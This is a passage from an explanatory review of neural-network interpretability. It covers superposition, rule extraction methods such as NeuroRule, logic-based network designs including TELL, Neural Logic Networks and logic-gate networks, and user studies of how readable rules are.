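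Suppose two nodes, n1 and n2, represent three features, P, Q and R. P adds 1 to n1, Q adds 1 to n2, and R subtracts 1 from both. The next layer can recover each feature with a weighted sum.

| Features present | n1 | n2 | Sum for P: 2n1 − n2 | Sum for Q: 2n2 − n1 | Sum for R: −n1 − n2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| R | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
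| P and Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| P and R | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Q and R | −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| P, Q and R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, each sum correctly shows whether its feature is present, except in the last row, where the three features cancel. If each feature is rare, all three will seldom occur together, so the network loses little by sharing the nodes.

An analyst who also cuts n1 and n2 at 0.5 gets two exact sentences:

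- n1 is on ↔ P ∧ ¬R
- n2 is on ↔ Q ∧ ¬R

But both nodes are off when only R is present, and also when no feature is present. The atoms "n1 is on" and "n2 is on" therefore can't distinguish these cases, although the next layer can from the actual values. Using three atoms per node, for negative, zero and positive, would recover the lost information. A simpler fix is to use the atom "−n1 − n2 is above 0.5", which describes a direction across both nodes. Sparse autoencoders are used to find directions of this kind.

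Superposition also makes interventions harder to interpret. If only R is present and an analyst sets n1 to 0, the two nodes have the values 0 and −1, the same as when P and R are both present. The next layer then detects P, although the input doesn't contain it. The analyst could easily conclude that the function of n1 is to suppress P.

Using directions instead of nodes still leaves open what the atoms of the rules should be. Sawant and Krejčí note that a sparse autoencoder may split one concept among several features or merge related concepts into one feature. Thrun observed in 1994 that single hidden nodes usually aren't clear logical entities when a representation is distributed, so he proved rules about the network as a whole.

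### The case for approximate rules

A description made of thousands of weights is of little use to an auditor, even if Thrun was right that networks are "their own best description". But an auditor can read a short approximate rule, test it on new cases, and sometimes run it as a program.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) searches for such rules by simulated evolution. It starts with 100 rule sets, favours those that agree best with the network, and recombines and alters them over 200 generations. It discards any alteration that makes a rule contradict itself, such as requiring an age below 20 and above 30. One version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions.

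They tested the method on three medical data sets, training the network only on patients whose measurements were not extreme. In one heart-disease experiment, favouring short rule sets reduced the average number of conditions from 75 to 6.5. The short rule sets were 86.8% accurate on similar patients, compared with 87.6% for the longer rule sets and 88.0% for the network.

The rules were often more accurate than the network on patients with extreme measurements. In one breast-cancer experiment, the network classified 75.9% of these patients correctly, while the rules, which averaged only 1.5 conditions, classified 92.5% correctly. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules capture general principles instead of noise. But the rules must give a different answer from the network for at least 16.6% of these patients. Like Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules, they gain accuracy by departing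 from the network's decisions.

In another experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues evolved the rules on random inputs labelled by the network, in case the original training data were no longer available. The rules became less accurate on real patients. In one breast-cancer experiment, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 82.4%. They think the network is unreliable where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduced its mistakes. If so, the less accurate rules may describe the network better over the whole input space.

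Experts can also edit the rules directly, for example to remove a bias. This doesn't change the network, so the edit only helps if people use the rules instead of the network.

### Rule extraction and mechanistic analysis

Sawant and Krejčí conclude that rule extraction and mechanistic analysis are "complementary rather than interchangeable". In their view, researchers use mechanistic analysis to find out which algorithm the network implements, and often use rule extraction to find out whether a compact program can summarise its behaviour. They add that extracted rules often approximate the model's decision boundary without describing its internal computation.

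In the small network, o ↔ b ∨ c is enough for the earlier check on the safety switch, but an engineer who wants to remove h1 to save space needs the node sentences.

One of the review's examples falls between the two categories. NeSyFOLD takes a trained image classifier and turns each node of its last convolutional layer into a true-or-false atom, using a threshold based on the average and variation of the node's activity. A learning program then writes rules with exceptions, and another step labels the atoms with concepts such as "bed" or "sink". The resulting program can classify images from the atoms the network supplies. The new system therefore uses the rules themselves for its final step, but they only approximate what the original network did at that point.

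Mechanistic tools can also misidentify a network's mechanism. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to imitate one layer of a model using more readable features. In their review of the available methods, Sawant and Krejčí report a warning that a transcoder may predict the layer's output accurately while computing it in a different way. Findings from these tools therefore need to be tested by intervention as well. The review doesn't formally assess the quality of the studies behind the methods.

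### Building networks from logical nodes

Some researchers avoid a gap between the rules and how the network decides by building networks that people can read as logic from the start. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) divides rule-based designs into four groups. Designs in one group replace ordinary nodes with adjustable versions of "and" and "or".

Thrun had already argued that requiring networks suited to rule extraction would exclude most existing ones and discourage distributed representations, which people often credit for networks' ability to generalise. Newer designs make it possible to see how much accuracy could be lost under such a requirement.

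A modest version keeps ordinary weighted sums but restricts the weights. AIhub's *TELL* (2025), a post by Alessio Ragno, describes a layer with a logistic activation and only positive weights. Its example is

y = σ(5x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 2.5)

With 0/1 inputs, the sum is positive if x₁ is on, or if x₂ and x₃ are both on, so the rule is x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃). The program finds this rule by adding weights in descending order, much like Mayer-Eichberger's search for sufficient sets. Ragno criticises methods that derive rules after training because the rules may not match the model's behaviour. *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) reports classification performance similar to other leading methods and closer agreement between rules and outputs.

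A layer with only positive weights can't express ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c) unless it also receives ¬a as an input. The exact match also depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. When only x₃ is on, the rule is false, but y is about 0.38. If another layer multiplied this value by 5 and subtracted 1.5, its sum would be positive, although the rules would predict that it was off.

In *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic*, Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025) use a TELL layer as an approximation when explaining networks that classify graphs. They report faithful, sparse and stable explanations. However, an approximation can disagree with the original model, so its fidelity needs checking again.

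### Neural Logic Networks

Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) change the nodes themselves in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*. In an "and" node, a positive weight is the estimated probability that the node requires a property, and a negative weight gives the estimated probability that it requires the property to be absent. Leaving aside a correction for missing information, an input x with positive weight w contributes the factor 1 − w(1 − x), and the node multiplies the factors.

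In one example, a node has weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". A light red ball gets the value 1 × 1 × 0.85 = 0.85, which is hard to interpret. After training, the program therefore sets each weight in turn to 0 or to its full value of 1 or −1, whichever gives the lower error. The weights in the example could become 1, −1 and 0, which means "a ball that is not green". The program then removes conditions and rules that don't help.

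The table compares these networks (NLN) with RRL, a similar design whose last layer is an ordinary weighted sum of rules, and with XGBoost, a strong classifier that isn't meant to be readable. Scores are F1, where 100 is perfect.

| Task | NLN score | NLN rules (conditions per rule) | RRL score | RRL rules (conditions per rule) | XGBoost score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 8.0 (3.0) | 100 | 313.6 (2.0) | 99.9 |
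| Chess endgame | 99.3 | 9.2 (5.6) | 99.5 | 461.8 (1.6) | 99.3 |
| Second MONK's problem | 79.2 | 18.6 (5.7) | 95.3 | 101.0 (2.1) | 87.9 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 6.8 (2.5) | 98.9 | 35.0 (1.1) | 99.0 |
| Adult income | 65.4 | 69.2 (22.5) | 80.3 | 2,855.2 (4.0) | 70.5 |
| Balance scale | 57.5 | 94.2 (12.1) | 73.9 | 691.6 (2.6) | 66.9 |

On tic-tac-toe, chess and kidney disease, the logical network is about as accurate as the others and has fewer than ten rules. On the other three tasks, it scores 5 to 9 points below XGBoost. RRL's lead of almost ten points over XGBoost on income is surprising, and the scores may not be fully comparable.

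The failures fit Thrun's concern. On the second MONK's problem, the logical networks found on average 53% of the 15 conjunctions that together express its short M-of-N rule. For the balance scale, the answer depends on comparing weight times distance on the two sides. Perreault and colleagues note that their network can represent this comparison only by listing all 625 cases.

Building the network from logic doesn't make the rules unique either. For tic-tac-toe, the task is to tell from the final board whether X has won. One network learned the eight winning lines. Another learned the rows and columns, but its rule for each diagonal was that X wins if there is no O on it. This rule is correct even when the diagonal has empty squares. Every other line crosses the diagonal, so O can't have won without a mark on it. If the board is full, the diagonal is all X. If it isn't, the game can only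 have ended because X won. The two rule sets agree on every possible final board, but each describes only how its own network decides, not how another network with the same answers does.

### Logic-gate networks and the problem of size

Logic-gate networks consist entirely of two-input gates, of which there are 16 kinds. Training adjusts a mixture of these kinds at each position, and the program then keeps only the strongest one, so the finished network is an ordinary digital circuit. One such network learned to produce a checkerboard pattern with six gates, one of them redundant, and a circuit that small can be understood completely by a person.

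Larger logic-gate networks can have millions of gates, and critics argue that networks of this size are no easier to read than ordinary ones. At five seconds per gate, reading a million gates would take 58 days without a break, and the reader might still not know what the whole circuit does. Even the network of 45 threshold nodes that tests for an odd number of active inputs is hard to recognise from its node sentences, although each sentence has at most two conditions.

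Every node in a logic-gate network is exactly 0 or 1, so nobody has to choose a threshold, and a SAT solver can work on the circuit itself rather than an approximation of it. This makes the network easier for a computer to analyse, although checking a rule may still be hard in the worst case. A person still needs a way to group the gates into larger steps.

### How much people can follow

Most of this research measures readability by counting rules or conditions. Kodavanti and colleagues describe their condition count as a proxy for explainability but didn't test it on people. Sawant and Krejčí assume that understanding falls sharply as the number of predicates grows. User studies partly support this assumption, but they also show that understanding depends on more than size.

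In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) had people answer questions using different representations of a model. People answered more slowly and less accurately when the models were larger, and they did better with decision tables than with trees or lists of rules. An auditor might therefore understand the small network better from its eight-row table than from its sentences, although a table quickly becomes too large as inputs are added.

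Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the kind of complexity. Participants had to predict a system's answer, check a suggested answer, or decide whether changing the input would affect that answer's correctness. Newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeated variables did.

This result is relevant to whether an explanation should keep hidden nodes. Each node name, such as h1, is a new concept that the reader has to remember. Replacing the name with its definition usually repeats some atoms. The study suggests that this can be worthwhile for short formulas, but the explanations it tested were far shorter than the 256-atom formula for an odd number of inputs.

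A raw count of conditions also doesn't reflect what the reader already knows. The eight rules for tic-tac-toe contain 24 conditions, but anyone who knows the game will recognise each rule as three in a row. Twenty-four conditions about unfamiliar medical measurements would probably take much longer to understand. Neither user study asked people to predict the effect of switching off a hidden node, so the studies provide little evidence about how well people understand a mechanism.
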